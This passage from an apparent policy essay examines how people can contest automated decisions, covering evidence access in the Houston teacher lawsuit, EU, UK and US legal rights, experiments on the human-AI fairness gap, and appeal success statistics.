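The quality of the explanation seemed to make little difference to whether people won. People with access to evidence won more than nine times in ten whether the organisation had explained its decision well, partly or not at all. Four people received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost.

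These figures are much weaker evidence than they look. Stewart coded every case himself, his tables disagree slightly about how many cases had ended, and 11 cases are very few. He also accepts that the pattern almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. Lawyers turn away clients who can't prove anything, and people with strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. So the comparison doesn't show that giving people evidence would raise their chances of winning from 9% to 93%. Stewart argues that people should have the evidence as a matter of fairness, so that a challenge fails only when the evidence doesn't support it.

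Stewart would let anyone who receives an adverse decision request access to a test version of the system within 30 days and try up to 50 altered inputs. In his example, Maria, who is 58, gets a score of 0.42 from a hiring program that requires 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. The employer doesn't have to hire her, but it has to justify the difference to somebody independent. Companies might cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, much as carmakers have cheated in emissions tests, so he also wants regulators to run unannounced checks.

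Evidence is only one of the things a person needs. Stewart lists five ways in which a challenge can fail:

- She isn't told why the decision went against her.
- She gets an explanation that she can't check.
- She has evidence but nowhere to take it.
- The people who hear her appeal have no standards for deciding it.
- She wins and nothing changes.

The deadline case doesn't quite fit any of these. The woman knows the reason for the decision and can check it. Even if the agency has an appeals office with a clear standard and the power to restore her payments, she still loses if that standard is the 28-day rule.

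### The Houston teachers

Between 2011 and 2016, the school district in Houston, Texas, based a significant part of teachers' evaluations on "value-added" scores, which estimate how much a teacher has improved pupils' test results. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores. According to Courthouse News, the district announced a goal of firing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The district's managers did the firing, so these weren't automated decisions in the narrow sense, but the teachers faced the same problem as people subject to such decisions.

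Houston's teachers already had a right to challenge a dismissal. Their union argued that Texas law also entitled them to hear the evidence against them in enough detail to show that it was mistaken. But SAS, the company that produced the scores, treated its method as a trade secret, so a teacher could not find out whether a mistake had lowered her score. Education Week (2017) reports that the district couldn't verify the scores either. A hearing before even a sympathetic official would therefore have achieved little, because the teacher could have said that she taught well but neither of them could have checked the score.

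The union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas treated the case as a conflict between a company's understandable secrecy and the constitutional right to due process. The judge refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure. He did dismiss their separate claim that the scores were too irrational a basis for firing anybody. Paige and Amrein-Beardsley (2020), in *Houston, We Have a Lawsuit*, call the ruling a significant departure, because federal courts had until then upheld the use of value-added scores to dismiss teachers. (Amrein-Beardsley was an expert witness for the teachers.)

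The district settled the case in October 2017, before trial, and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores that they couldn't independently test or challenge. According to the American Federation of Teachers, this ended the practice in Houston because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standards.

The teachers won the part of their case about evidence but lost the part about whether the district should have used such scores at all. The woman's complaint, like the part they lost, is about the policy itself. American judges generally uphold a public body's policy if it has some rational basis, and a 28-day deadline surely has one.

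### Three kinds of right to a human

According to *The right to human decision*, a 2026 survey, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have all endorsed some right to a human decision. The survey distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out and have a human decide instead, and a right to keep machines out of certain decisions altogether. It adds that hybrids of human and machine will make it harder to tell who or what made a decision.

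Many of these endorsements are in ethics guidelines, which people cannot enforce in court. Some countries have binding rules. When an automated decision significantly affects someone, China's Personal Information Protection Law lets them demand an explanation and refuse the decision if a machine made it alone. Canada's federal government requires its departments to have a human make the final decision when the impact on people is high.

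### Article 22 and the credit scores

The European Union's main provision, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

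A customer refused by a bank's program can therefore demand that a human get involved. The woman's position is less certain because a national law would normally authorise an automated decision about a state benefit. Article 22 requires that law to include "suitable measures" to protect her but does not list them, so her right to contest the decision would depend mostly on her country's legislation. In many countries she could appeal under ordinary benefits law, whether a person or a program had stopped the payments.

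Article 22 doesn't specify the grounds on which someone may contest a decision, or what the human who intervenes has to do. Someone who can't resolve the matter with the organisation can complain to the data protection authority or go to court. Courts have had to decide case by case how much a human must contribute before a decision is no longer solely automated.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the Article in two rulings on credit scoring. The first concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells lenders estimates of how likely people are to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had reached her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023, the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Article might not have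 applied to either company, because the lender's decision would not have been solely automated and SCHUFA would not have made a decision at all.

The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that he was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how his data had been used to reach the result, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling him how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. Freiesleben and colleagues show that this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, is poor evidence that a decision was wrong.

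The Court also ruled that if a company claims disclosure would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. A Houston teacher with the same right could at least have had someone independent examine SAS's method.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European law already gives people more than this. They read the right to express one's point of view as a right to submit facts that the decision neglected, and think the right to an explanation may cover testing the model with altered data. They also argue for a right to know how far equally good models disagree, based partly on a recital, an introductory paragraph of the GDPR, that calls for organisations to minimise errors. This claim is the least secure, because recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create rights. Stewart points out that the SCHUFA ruling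 did not address whether people may test the system.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The new text would list the circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. This would make it easier for organisations to justify using automated decisions, but it doesn't address how people may contest them.

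### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates the people who build and use AI systems. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, which include those for deciding on public benefits, credit and hiring, to design them so that humans can oversee them and disregard or reverse their output. The article gives the person being judged no rights, and doesn't require the overseer to listen to her. The EU has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for uses like these.

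Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation if someone uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects her, and she thinks the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 also applies when a human made the final decision, so it could have helped someone in the Houston teachers' position to find out what part the score had played. But it gives no right to test the system, to have a human make the decision or to have the decision reversed.

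### Britain and the United States

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by machine alone, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records, but they must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards don't depend on a contract or consent, so a British claimant can invoke them against a benefits agency. In this respect the Act protects claimants better than the European text does, even though it makes automation easier. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and lets ministers specify what that means.

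The United States has no general equivalent. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 entitles people to learn the main reasons when a lender turns them down because of a credit report, and to dispute inaccurate information in it. Stewart estimates that Americans bring about eight million such disputes a year. The right to dispute errors helps Ana with her repaid debt but not Ben with his new job, because his record contained no mistake. New York City requires independent audits of some automated hiring tools, but the results are averages for thousands of people, so a rejected applicant can't use them to show what happened to her.

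State laws go further. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, would let people correct their data and appeal important decisions, with human review if technically feasible, but the legislature postponed it before it took effect. California's privacy regulations require many businesses, from January 2027, to let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. A business generally doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with the power to overturn the decision. These regulations don't bind government agencies, so they would not help the woman.

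In September 2026, California also banned employers from firing people solely on an AI system's decision. Rights of this kind keep machines out of a decision, or at least stop them from making it alone. But in Houston, human managers fired the teachers, and the teachers still couldn't check the scores.

| | Who can use it? | On what grounds? | Before whom? | Must a human decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
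| GDPR, Article 22 | People subject to a significant, solely automated decision under a contract or by consent | Not specified | The organisation, then a data protection authority or court | A human must intervene on request |
| UK Act of 2025 | People subject to any significant, solely automated decision | Not specified | The organisation, then the regulator or a court | A human must intervene on request |
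| AI Act, Article 86 | People significantly affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system | An adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights, for an explanation only | The organisation using the system | No |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Anyone with a credit report | Inaccurate or incomplete information | The credit bureau or whoever supplied the data | No |
| California's privacy regulations | People dealing with the businesses they cover | None needed to opt out | The business | Only if the person opts out or appeals |

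None of these laws requires the human who steps in to consider whether the rule itself was too harsh. In Britain, the woman could use every right the 2025 Act gives her and still reach only an official with no power to make an exception.

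## What do people who are judged by machines care about?

The woman might rather deal with an official than with a program, even if the official has no power to make an exception and restore her benefit. Psychologists and legal scholars have run many experiments on such preferences. They usually find a human-AI fairness gap, meaning that people rate a procedure as fairer when a human decides than when a machine does. It is harder to establish why people prefer the human. The reason matters because, if they only want fewer mistakes, their preference doesn't support premise 1 once machines become accurate.

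### Two explanations from procedural justice

Research on procedural justice asks why people care how a decision is made, as well as whether it goes their way. In 1975 John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued that people want a say because it gives them some control over the result. On this account, an appeal is worth having because it may reverse a mistake. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later argued that people also treat a procedure as a sign of their standing. If an authority listens to them, they conclude that they count, even if it decides against them. These accounts resemble the instrumental and non-instrumental reasons for a hearing, but they describe what people value, which may differ from what people are owed.

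*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) describes some older experiments that support the standing account. Robert Folger found in 1977 that having a voice made people feel less unjustly treated even when it didn't improve their outcome. Lind and colleagues found in 1990 that people gave higher fairness ratings when they had a voice, even if they spoke too late to change the decision. Other evidence is mixed. In a 2022 study, people wanted AI decisions to be interpretable however accurate the system was, but they thought interpretability less important as accuracy rose.

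The two accounts make different predictions about what happens when a system errs more often. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects a share w of qualified applicants, and an appeal would correct a share c of those mistakes. The appeal then lowers a qualified applicant's chance of ending up wrongly rejected by

w × c

If c is a half, this is 5 percentage points when the system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, and 15 points when it wrongly rejects 30%. On the error-correction account, applicants should therefore value the appeal about three times as much with the worse system. The standing account gives them no reason to value it more, because offering an appeal treats applicants as people who count, however often the system errs.

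### A choice between two hiring systems

Wang and colleagues tested these predictions on 1,919 Americans who were looking for work, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About three-quarters said an AI system had evaluated them before. Each participant saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose the one in each pair they would rather be evaluated by.

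The systems differed in six features. The AI decided alone, advised a human who decided, or screened applicants before a human decided among those who passed. The system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. It could also include an explanation, an opt-out (a human evaluation from the start), an appeal to a human after a rejection, and an independent audit for bias.

This design is called a conjoint experiment. A computer set each feature at random and independently of the others, so the difference in how often people chose systems with and without a feature measures that feature's effect, averaged over everything else. For example, people chose systems with an appeal 57.9% of the time and systems without one 42.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues put the effect of an appeal at 15.6 percentage points.

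| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen | Change in that increase as wrongful rejections rise from 10% to 30% (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides | 0.272 | −0.046 (−0.067 to −0.025) |
| Appeal | 0.156 | +0.001 (−0.020 to 0.022) |
| Opt-out | 0.129 | +0.005 (−0.016 to 0.026) |
| Explanation | 0.128 | +0.010 (−0.011 to 0.030) |
| Bias audit | 0.068 | +0.012 (−0.009 to 0.032) |

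Having a human decide mattered about as much to these job seekers as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%, which raised a system's chance of being chosen by 28.5 percentage points. The difference between the two effects was within the margin of error. The bias audit mattered least, perhaps because an applicant can't use it to get her own case looked at again.

The value of an appeal hardly changed as errors became more common. A small, statistically non-significant change is weak evidence of stability by itself, since a study may be too small to detect a real change. Wang and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test. Before examining the data, they published a plan to treat any change smaller than 0.05 in either direction as negligible. They then tested whether they could rule out both a rise and a fall of 0.05 or more, which required the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between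 −0.05 and +0.05. The results met this criterion for the appeal, the opt-out and the audit, and for the explanation, which they analysed separately. The results for the appeal and the opt-out would also have met a limit of 0.03.

The choice of 0.05 is a matter of judgement, but the error-correction account predicts a much larger change. Each percentage point off the error rate was worth about 0.014 to these participants. If they expected appeals to correct half of all wrongful rejections, an appeal should have been worth about 0.07 at the lowest error rate and 0.21 at the highest, a rise of 0.14. Even a rise of 0.022, the top of the confidence interval, would mean they expected appeals to correct only about 8% of wrongful rejections. An appeal that corrected so few would be worth about 0.01 at the lowest error rate, but its measured effect there was 0.150. So if participants were reasoning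 this way, most of the appeal's value to them came from something else.

They may not have been reasoning in this way. Wang and colleagues say that their design can't explain why the change was so small. Applicants might trust appeals less when a system makes many mistakes, which would cancel out the greater need for them. They might also take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests. The average payment implies that participants spent about five minutes on the whole task, so they may have just counted the good features in each column. The value of every feature would then stay the same, whatever people cared about.

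Having a human decide was the exception, because its effect failed the equivalence test. The error-correction account predicts that this effect grows as errors become more common, but it fell overall. It was 0.285 when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%. Wang and colleagues don't conclude that people want a human less when errors are common, because the change was no longer statistically significant when they used a different standard model.

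Participants' views of the two arrangements involving a human are more puzzling. If the AI screens applicants first, no human sees the applications it rejects, so for those applicants the decision is as automated as one made by the date check. Yet participants valued this arrangement almost as much as one in which the AI only made suggestions (0.257 against 0.287), and the difference didn't grow as wrongful rejections rose. Many may have noticed the words "human decides" without asking which applicants the human would decide about.

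### Robot judges

Experiments on courts usually ask people to judge how someone else was treated, whereas in hiring people were choosing a system for themselves. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) gave Americans short descriptions of a consumer dispute, a bail decision or a criminal sentence. The descriptions varied in whether the judge was a human or an algorithm, whether there was a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable, meaning a person could understand how the judge had reached it.

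People rated human judges as fairer than AI judges, with averages of 4.4 and slightly under 4 on a seven-point scale, according to Innovation Origins. But being able to speak at a hearing raised the ratings of both, and an AI judge that held a hearing and gave an interpretable decision scored as well as a human judge who did neither.

That comparison gives the machine two advantages, so it doesn't show that people are indifferent between a good robot court and a good human one. It is still realistic for someone whose alternative is the clerk with the rule book. If an agency replaced him with a language model that let claimants make their case and gave reasons for its decisions, claimants might think the new procedure no less fair.

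Chen and colleagues also examined how well people's other beliefs about the procedures explained the gap in fairness ratings. Beliefs about how accurate and thorough the judge was explained more of it than beliefs about whether the person had a voice or the judge understood her position. Chen and colleagues suggest that if algorithms prove more accurate, the gap may eventually shrink or disappear.

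This supports the error-correction account, but the hiring experiment counts against it. Wang and colleagues told participants each system's error rate, and participants still preferred a human decider. If they had wanted a human only to avoid wrongful rejections, stating the rate should have removed most of the preference. The two results are compatible if people expect a human to be more thorough in ways the error rate doesn't capture, or if they care about different things in courts and in hiring. The robot-court evidence is also weaker on this point, because the analysis was exploratory and relied on beliefs that the researchers measured but did not vary. Some people may call a robot judge inaccurate because they dislike the idea of one.

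### A letter with reasons

The woman's agency would probably find it cheaper to write better letters than to hold hearings. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested how much reasons help. At a Max Planck institute in Germany, they showed 4,250 people three official decisions, about an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother who wanted a daycare place, and a student who had applied for a master's degree. Each letter either bore a human signature or stated that the decision was fully automated. There were five versions of the reasons:

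- no reasons at all
- a statement that the decision followed "the applicable regulations"
- the general criteria for such decisions
- the criteria and what had caused the result in this case
- the criteria and what would have changed the result

The fourth version of the daycare letter, for instance, said the mother's chosen centres were full. The fifth said she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.

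People rated the human decisions as fairer whichever reasons they came with. But the gap was more than 0.47 points on a seven-point scale for the first three versions, and only 0.17 when the letter gave the cause and 0.21 when it said what would have changed the result. Individual reasons also improved the ratings of human decisions, but by less. On Henning and Langenbach's estimates, people rated an automated letter that gave the cause about 0.64 points higher than a signed letter that gave no reasons. Once the letter gave individual reasons, the gap between human and automated decisions almost vanished for the university place, but a statistically significant gap of 0.26 to 0.36 remained for the daycare place.

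The sentence about "the applicable regulations" also raised ratings, by 0.39 points for human decisions and 0.30 for automated ones. The applicant learns nothing from it, since every public decision is supposed to follow the regulations. Yet in the university case, it was rated about as highly as the individual reasons when a human had signed the letter. The fifth version, a counterfactual explanation, is also less useful for contesting a decision than its ratings suggest. The woman might find such a letter fairer than silence, but it would not help her get her money back.

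### A right to object or a person keeping watch

If people want to do something about a decision, a right to appeal should matter more to them than having a person supervise the system. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a study of 267 people. Participants read about Kim, whose bank had used an algorithm to refuse her a loan for a house or a holiday. The versions of the story differed in whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee oversaw the system, and whether Kim could contest the decision.

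Giving people a way to contest the decision clearly raised their ratings of how fair the procedure was. Human oversight had no detectable effect, and in a further analysis the data were about seven times more probable if oversight made no difference than if it did. Oversight may have slightly lowered people's confidence that the bank treated everyone consistently and without bias.

The employee in this story checked only cases where the algorithm had low confidence in its prediction, so he may never have looked at Kim's. This could explain why oversight mattered so little here when having a human decide mattered so much to the job seekers. Yurrita Semperena's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, reports a later study which found that human intervention increased perceived fairness. The 2023 result is therefore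 best read as a finding about one weak kind of oversight.

Yurrita and colleagues compared two kinds of appeal. In one, Kim could raise objections and send in new information, and the same system reconsidered the application. In the other, a human who hadn't been involved before made a fresh decision from the original information. People rated the two about equally fair. But each appeal lacked something the other provided, so this result doesn't show that people are indifferent to whether a human hears an appeal. The woman in the missed-deadline case needs to submit her hospital letter *and* have it reach someone who can act on it. In an exploratory analysis, people thought the appeal to a new human was more ethical, which is a hint that the human mattered.

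Neither appeal made people feel that Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating of Kim's voice in the process was −1.84 with no appeal, −0.81 with an appeal to the same system, and −0.65 with an appeal to a new human. When Yurrita and colleagues asked what would have made the process fairer, some participants wanted Kim to be able to discuss the case with a person. Others liked that a standard process treated everybody the same, and 47 of the 267 mentioned its speed.

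### A human with the last word

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia later joined Langenbach and Yoan Hermstrüwer to study a common compromise, in which a judge consults an algorithm's recommendation but keeps the final say. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants, who again rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. The human judge's review was sometimes thorough and sometimes brief (Hermstrüwer, 2026, in a seminar summary with the same title).

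People thought the algorithm less fair than the human judge, but putting a human in charge of the final decision removed the gap, even when the judge gave the case minimal scrutiny. The gap closed completely among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. Black liberals may have been more alert to the possibility that the judge was approving a biased recommendation, though this is a guess. The finding about race also needs some caution, because descriptions of the research differ. According to Hermstrüwer's summary, Black participants rated the human-and-algorithm courts as less fair than White participants did. Another seminar announcement, NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, reports that a fairness gap persisted among Black participants but was much smaller than among White participants.

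In their 2026 article, Chen and colleagues warn that people's indifference to how carefully the human reviews a case creates a risk of "human-washing", in which an institution adds a human who does almost nothing and the public then accepts a bad algorithmic process as fair. The woman's agency could do this cheaply by keeping the date check and paying someone to glance at each result and click "confirm". Her benefit would stop on the same day for the same reason, and her hospital stay would count for no more than before, but other people might now think the agency had treated her fairly.

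The hiring experiment suggests that the same trick could work on applicants, since they gave almost full credit to a human who would never see the rejected applications. It wouldn't work everywhere. Having an employee check only uncertain loans didn't improve the bank's ratings, and Henning and Langenbach cite earlier research in which more human oversight did make public decisions seem fairer. One explanation for most of these results is that people ask whether a human *decides* and think much less about what he does beforehand. If so, they are easiest to mislead where a human formally has the last word. These experiments don't show how such reviewers behave in practice.

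### From what people think to what they are owed

An institution has a practical reason to care about these opinions even if they are mistaken. People obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, and *Fair governance with humans and machines* treats their judgements as normatively relevant partly for that reason. But this is a reason to do whatever makes people comply. It gives an agency no reason to pay for a reviewer who reads the file if one who only clicks "confirm" has the same effect on public opinion.

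The experiments bear more directly on Huq's suggestion that wanting a human to talk to may be little more than an aesthetic preference. Job seekers gave a human decider as much weight as a large cut in wrongful rejections, which would be surprising if the preference were merely aesthetic, though people can have strong tastes. But they only said which system they wanted, and wanting a human decider doesn't show that they would be wronged without one. The robot court and loan studies come closer to the moral question because they asked about fairness, but most of those participants were judging what happened to a stranger in a short story.

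About 77% of the job seekers chose systems with a human more often than systems in which the AI decided alone, so the average preference may not be shared by everyone. Each person made only eight choices, which is too few to be sure of any individual's preference. A claimant in the minority might sincerely prefer the date check.

People's moral opinions are better evidence when they change with the things that could make a moral difference. These opinions did so only in part. People gave more credit for individual reasons than for an empty reference to the regulations, and more for a right to contest a decision than for no such right. But they also gave some credit for the empty reference, and as much for a brief review as for a thorough one. Their support for hearings and reasons therefore deserves more weight than their satisfaction with any particular arrangement that claims to provide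 them.

The standing account faces a related difficulty as support for premise 2. If people value an appeal because it makes them feel respected, the agency could produce that feeling without respecting them, by offering an appeal it never intends to grant. If only the feeling mattered, the agency would then have given claimants everything it owed them. Anyone who thinks human-washing cheats claimants must believe they are owed something more, and we can't learn what that is from an opinion survey.

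The evidence also has a gap that matters for the woman, since nobody in these experiments depended on the decision for food or rent. A job seeker who dislikes an employer's system can apply somewhere else, and Wang and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether the same pattern holds for people who can't. A claimant who needs the decision to go her way to eat or pay rent may care far more about errors than the job seekers did, or may find it much worse to have nobody to argue with.

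## What happens when people appeal to a human?

A human reviewer can help a claimant who depends on a benefit for food or rent only if her appeal reaches them. She must learn that a machine made the decision, find out where to file, do so in time, get someone to read her appeal, win, and recover what she lost. People drop out at each stage, often for reasons unrelated to whether they were right.

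### From the refusal to the refund

Many people never learn that a machine judged them. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms that remove a post or suspend an account to give the user a statement of reasons, which must mention any use of automation. Platforms also send these statements to a public database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million of them from the second half of 2025. X had marked nearly all its decisions as non-automated, although it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram had marked no decisions as fully automated, although their periodic reports described heavy use of automation. If users' notices contain the same information, many people have no reason to suspect that nobody looked at their post. They can still complain under the DSA, but they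 won't think to use the separate rights that come with a solely automated decision.

An institution can also make it hard to find out how to reach a human. Under Robodebt, Australia's scheme for recovering alleged benefit overpayments, the welfare department first wrote to people asking them to explain their income. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Many former claimants had moved house since the department last wrote to them. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact.

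Those who did respond needed evidence. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the department now wanted proof of what they had earned up to five years earlier. Some people's employers had gone out of business, and others were embarrassed to tell a former boss that they had claimed benefits.

Most Americans whose health insurer refuses to approve a treatment never appeal. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance for people covered by Medicare, the federal programme for older and some disabled people, and they often require a doctor to get the insurer's approval before a treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests, and that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals. The figures don't show why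 the others didn't appeal. Some doctors presumably agreed with the insurer or chose another treatment, and some patients were probably too ill to argue.

Filing an appeal doesn't guarantee that anybody reviews the case. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can take a dispute with a platform to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. By the end of March it had decided nearly 10,300. In 72% of those decisions, the platform had not sent the disputed material, so the centre found for the user by default without reviewing anything.

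People with suspended accounts fared worst. They brought more than 5,000 eligible disputes, and the centre could see the relevant content in fewer than 150 of them. Platforms sometimes replied that they couldn't find the content. YouTube told Courthouse News that it would not share users' data without an agreement that protected their privacy.

A user who wins may still get nothing back, because the centre's decisions don't bind the platforms. The platforms also don't consistently say whether they have carried the decisions out. The centre takes 65 days on average to decide a case. A Czech photographer who complained in December 2025 about the removal of a nude portrait got it back in March 2026. A wait like that would be much harder for the woman whose benefit stopped in April.

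### How many appeal, and how many win

| | Who looks again? | How many challenges? | How many succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | The insurer | About 470,000 (11.5% of refusals) | 80.7%, wholly or partly |
| Complaints to platforms, first two years of the DSA | The platform | 165 million | 30% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | An independent body | About 12,400 eligible disputes | 59% of the 2,907 it could review |

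The middle row comes from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Act forbids platforms from deciding these complaints by automated means alone. The Medicare figures cover all refusals, whether software or a person made them, so they show how an appeal system performs rather than how accurate insurers' software is.

The DSA figures don't include a reliable count of the decisions that people could have appealed. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a post on Maynard's personal blog, compiles the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints in that period and reversed 46% of the decisions. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok's periodic report claimed 259 million moderation actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, but that TikTok had entered only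 169 million in the public database. The complaints come to about 6% of the larger number and 9% of the smaller. Both percentages are rough, since some complaints come from people who wanted TikTok to remove someone else's post.

Very few users take a complaint beyond the platform. Maynard counts 45.3 million complaints with a reported outcome across all the large platforms, and just under 15,000 disputes that went to outside bodies, or about one dispute for every 3,000 complaints.

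Success rates vary widely within each system. Among the large Medicare Advantage insurers, Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed refusals and Kaiser reversed 51%. In traditional Medicare, which is government-run and requires approval for far fewer services, only 29% of first-level appeals succeeded in 2022. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 63% of decisions to leave a post up, 52% of decisions to take one down, and about 35% of the few account suspensions it could review.

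### What an 81% success rate means

An insurer could cite its 81% reversal rate as proof that its appeals work, and a critic could cite it as proof that the first decisions are terrible. KFF also mentions that the doctor's original request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied, in which case the insurer may have been right both to refuse the request and to grant the appeal.

The reversal rate can't settle the matter because people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused. They tend to expect to win, or to have a doctor willing to write a letter. In an invented example, two insurers each refuse 1,000 requests, 200 of them wrongly. The first makes appealing so tiresome that only 50 people do it, all of them wrongly refused, and 45 win, a reversal rate of 90%. The second puts a simple form on its website and gets 400 appeals. Of these, 160 come from people it wrongly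 refused, and 144 of them win. The other 240 were rightly refused and lose. The second insurer's reversal rate is only 36%, but it has corrected more than three times as many mistakes.

Reversals still set a minimum for the number of mistakes. Three researchers at Meta, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, work this out for content moderation. Let D be the number of adverse decisions, R the number reversed on appeal, and ε the share of reversals that didn't concede a real mistake, for instance because the user sent new evidence. Then

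share of decisions that were wrong ≥ (1 − ε) × R / D

This holds whoever chooses to appeal. If few people do, the minimum falls further below the true figure, but it never rises above it.

Medicare Advantage insurers reversed roughly 380,000 of 4.1 million refusals, or about 9%. They upheld another 2% on review, and nobody reviewed the remaining 88.5%. If every reversal corrected a real mistake and every upheld refusal was right, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. If a third of the reversals happened only because of new paperwork, the minimum drops to about 6%.

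"Wrong" here means wrong by the institution's own standard. If an appeals officer rechecks the woman's dates and upholds the refusal, the refusal counts as correct, and her complaint about the rule will not appear in statistics of this kind.

A high success rate can also mean that nobody considered the cases. Maynard reports that outside bodies decided 85.5% of disputes against the platforms in late 2025, and wonders whether the strongest cases reach these bodies or the platforms are too lenient towards themselves. Default decisions may explain much of this high rate. If Appeals Centre Europe counted its default decisions as wins for users, its own rate would rise from 59% to 88%.

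### 800 corrected, 9,200 left

Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 claims and 10% of the refusals are wrong. If a tenth of the 10,000 people it wrongly refused appeal, and 80% of them win, the appeals correct 800 errors and leave 9,200. In general,

errors left = N × e × (1 − a × w)

where N is the number of refusals, e the share that are wrong, a the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and w the share of those appeals that succeed.

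Even reviewers who never missed a good case would correct only 200 more errors. If the agency halved its error rate without changing the appeal system, only 4,600 errors would remain. To get the same result through appeals, with 80% still succeeding, the share of wrongly refused people who appeal would have to rise from a tenth to more than two-thirds.

The formula supports Huq's view that institutions should concentrate on the quality of the first decision. But it leaves out the people who appeal with bad cases and win, and the months that people with good cases spend waiting. It counts every error equally, although the people who appeal may be those with the most to lose. It also gives no weight to being heard, which matters a good deal if a person has a claim to a hearing whatever the result.

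More importantly, the formula counts each successful appeal as correcting only one error. Suppose the 800 successful appeals revealed a fault that had caused half of all the mistakes. If the agency fixed the fault and reopened the other cases, the appeals would lead to far more corrections than the formula counts. A claimant who wins can therefore help thousands who never complained, but only if the agency is willing to learn from the appeals it loses.

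### Will the reviewer disagree with the machine?

The share of good appeals that succeed, w, also depends on the reviewer. If half the reviewers confirmed every machine decision, w would fall from 80% to 40%, and the agency would correct 400 errors instead of 800.

People often defer to machines. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require it to show that the algorithm's use is justified and that the planned oversight works, and then to let the public examine the evidence.

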